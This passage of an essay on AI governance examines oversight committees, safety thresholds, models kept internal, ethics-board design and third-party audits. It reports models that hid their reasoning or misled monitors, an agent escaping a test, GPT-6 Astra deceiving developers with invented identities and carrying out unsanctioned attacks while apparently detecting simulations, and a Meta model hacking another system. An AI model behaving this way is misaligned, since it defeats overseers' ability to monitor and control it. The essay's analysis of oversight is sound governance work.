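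Such a record would still miss safeguards that staff added because they expected a refusal. The effect of that expectation may be large. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. Comparing models just inside and just outside a committee's remit might detect some of this effect, but the comparison would be rough because there are so few frontier models.

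### Where disagreement goes

If reviewers and managers disagree and neither gives way, the argument tends to move to something the reviewers don't control, as described in the relocation objection.

Pressure on a review body may shift to who its members are, as it did when Altman and Sutskever discussed asking Toner to leave OpenAI's board, and when President Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook from the Fed. Staff changes can matter too. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, according to NeuronFeed. A committee that relies on safety staff for candid information will hear less if there are fewer of them.

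A company that expects to lose an argument about a model can avoid it by changing the threshold that would trigger a review, which attracts less attention than the argument would. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice in five months, and no outside reviewer had to agree.

Even if the threshold stays fixed, people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. METR and Anthropic differed over automated research, and OpenAI and the Midas Project differed over the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex. Such disagreements can be honest, as the one about naproxen in the VIGOR trial probably was, but the side that holds the data has a large advantage.

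The word "release" leaves room for argument as well, as Microsoft's test in India showed. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she isn't a neutral witness. If she is right, management decided on its own that the launch wasn't important enough to tell the board about.

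Kolter interprets his committee's remit broadly. He told an interviewer that it covers "the entire swath" of safety and security issues, and Fortune (2025) gives the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. The remit has no published definition, so a future chair or management could interpret it more narrowly.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also avoid a release review by never releasing the model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of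 the models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That leaves open what OpenAI would do with a model it held back. Anthropic's spokesperson answered more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides.

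Mills's sources are anonymous, and some may want to influence the debate they describe. But there are many of them, and neither company denied in its quoted reply that the debate is taking place. Outsiders have much less evidence about how dangerous the models are.

Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the Hugging Face intrusion showed that an agent can still escape a test. It also keeps the model from reviewers who act mainly at launch, such as OpenAI's committee and the US government. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, but management approves those reports.

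A developer may have strong reasons to keep using such a model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills reports that some people think one solution is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. A company could then earn money from a model it had never released in the usual sense, and people would dispute whether this counted as a release.

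Even cancelling a release may leave development largely unchanged. According to Jackson, OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra while it works on the failings that kept Astra off the market.

### Testing the design advice

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) predates most of these events. It distinguishes external boards, which can bind a company by contract, from internal ones, which get information more easily but which management or the directors can disband. Even a contract has limits, because the worst legal consequence of breaking it is liability. OpenAI's committee is internal, but the company's agreements with two states give the committee some of the legal strength of an external board.

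When Schuett and colleagues wrote, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board at an AI company with binding powers. It can overrule Meta on what may appear on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had funded the board's $20m annual budget several years in advance through a trust, so that the company could not easily use money as leverage. No single post matters much to Meta's revenue, so Aghion and Tirole would expect the company to delegate such decisions. A board that reviewed frontier models would need at least as much money and would probably find it harder to get.

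Other boards in the paper failed quickly. Google shut down an advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven board members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Both boards depended on goodwill, from employees at Google and management at Axon, and had no other source of support when they lost it.

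Schuett and colleagues also warn that requiring too large a majority can bias a board towards inaction. Whether that is a fault depends on what happens when the board doesn't act. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) deliberately uses this bias to favour caution. She imagines a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at every kind of thinking) and would require a supermajority of its board to approve each major step.

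A board's voting rule affects how often it stops a model, even when its members' doubts are the same. Suppose each of five members independently has a 30% chance of doubting that a model is safe, and those who doubt it vote to block. If four votes are needed to proceed, two doubters can stop the model, and the board stops it 47% of the time. Under a simple majority, the board stops it 16% of the time. If four votes are needed to block, it does so 3% of the time.

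Hastings-Woodhouse's board would vote before and after the first stage of training, before internal use, and whenever the model was due to get access to new systems, data or computing power. At each point, technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing was safe. Any member of the technical staff could also trigger a short halt, as workers on a Toyota production line can, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

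This would fill the gap in training and internal use and make someone answerable for tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

The proposal would be harder to apply to a company because, unlike a single government project, a company's board would have to worry about less careful American rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted Congress to give her proposed board binding authority. One of her models was a nuclear safety board whose members the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on independent agencies, such members may have less protection than she expected.

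Homewood and colleagues propose a more limited kind of review, in which an outside firm checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A compliance reviewer would have had no reason to object when Anthropic removed its pause rule, provided the company followed its procedure for amendments.

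Even the most comprehensive version of the proposed review leaves management with most of its authority. The company would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas, but it would choose those areas and could decide which of the reviewer's findings to accept. The proposal also recommends replacing optional wording with commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that". Anthropic's pause rule already had that form, which made it clearer and so harder to ignore, but Anthropic could still repeal it almost as easily.

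*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies a related weakness in current practice: developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses confidential information. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's Risk Report was limited in all three ways. The paper also calls for meaningful standards that companies have strong incentives to meet.

### What delegation costs

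Reviews take time, and delay can do harm, as OpenAI argued about the staged release of GPT-5.6. A slow board may also fail to stop something dangerous. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board which can meet only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency.

Reviewers may also refuse too often, because people will blame a board for a disaster it allowed but few will notice the benefits of a model it blocked. In the invented example, a release is worth $1bn and a disaster would cost society $200bn, so a 0.2% chance of disaster means an expected loss of $0.4bn. Refusal would give up a net $0.6bn, but a board worried about its reputation might refuse anyway. The government may have made this mistake with Fable 5, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things.

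Hastings-Woodhouse accepts a high risk of refusal. She thinks very advanced models may become possible to train before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them, so pauses are likely. Accepting that risk is reasonable if the danger is as great as she believes. But if a company's board refused every model, managers would have a strong motive to get rid of it and a respectable excuse for doing so.

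Reviewers are hard to hold to account if they keep their reasons secret. OpenAI's committee presumably cleared GPT-6 Astra for release on 3 September. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers, according to Jackson. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. The committee may have known about this behaviour and thought the safeguards sufficient, or it may have relied on tests that missed it. Schuett and colleagues suggest a central organisation to oversee such boards, but that organisation would also need oversight.

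Bringing in outsiders also creates risks. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured something, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also warn that it can become unclear who is accountable when several firms share a review. After an accident like Meta's, the developer and the tester can each blame the other.

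Managers and staff may also feel less responsible once somebody else can say no. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. Suppose staff catch 90% of dangerous models and a board catches half of the rest, so 5% get through. If the staff relax and catch only 70%, 15% get through, which is more than the 10% that careful staff would miss without a board. None of the eight cases provides clear evidence of this, although Microsoft defended an early release of GPT-4 technology by saying that a review body had approved it. A company could reduce the risk by making its chief executive sign the safety case before the board sees it.
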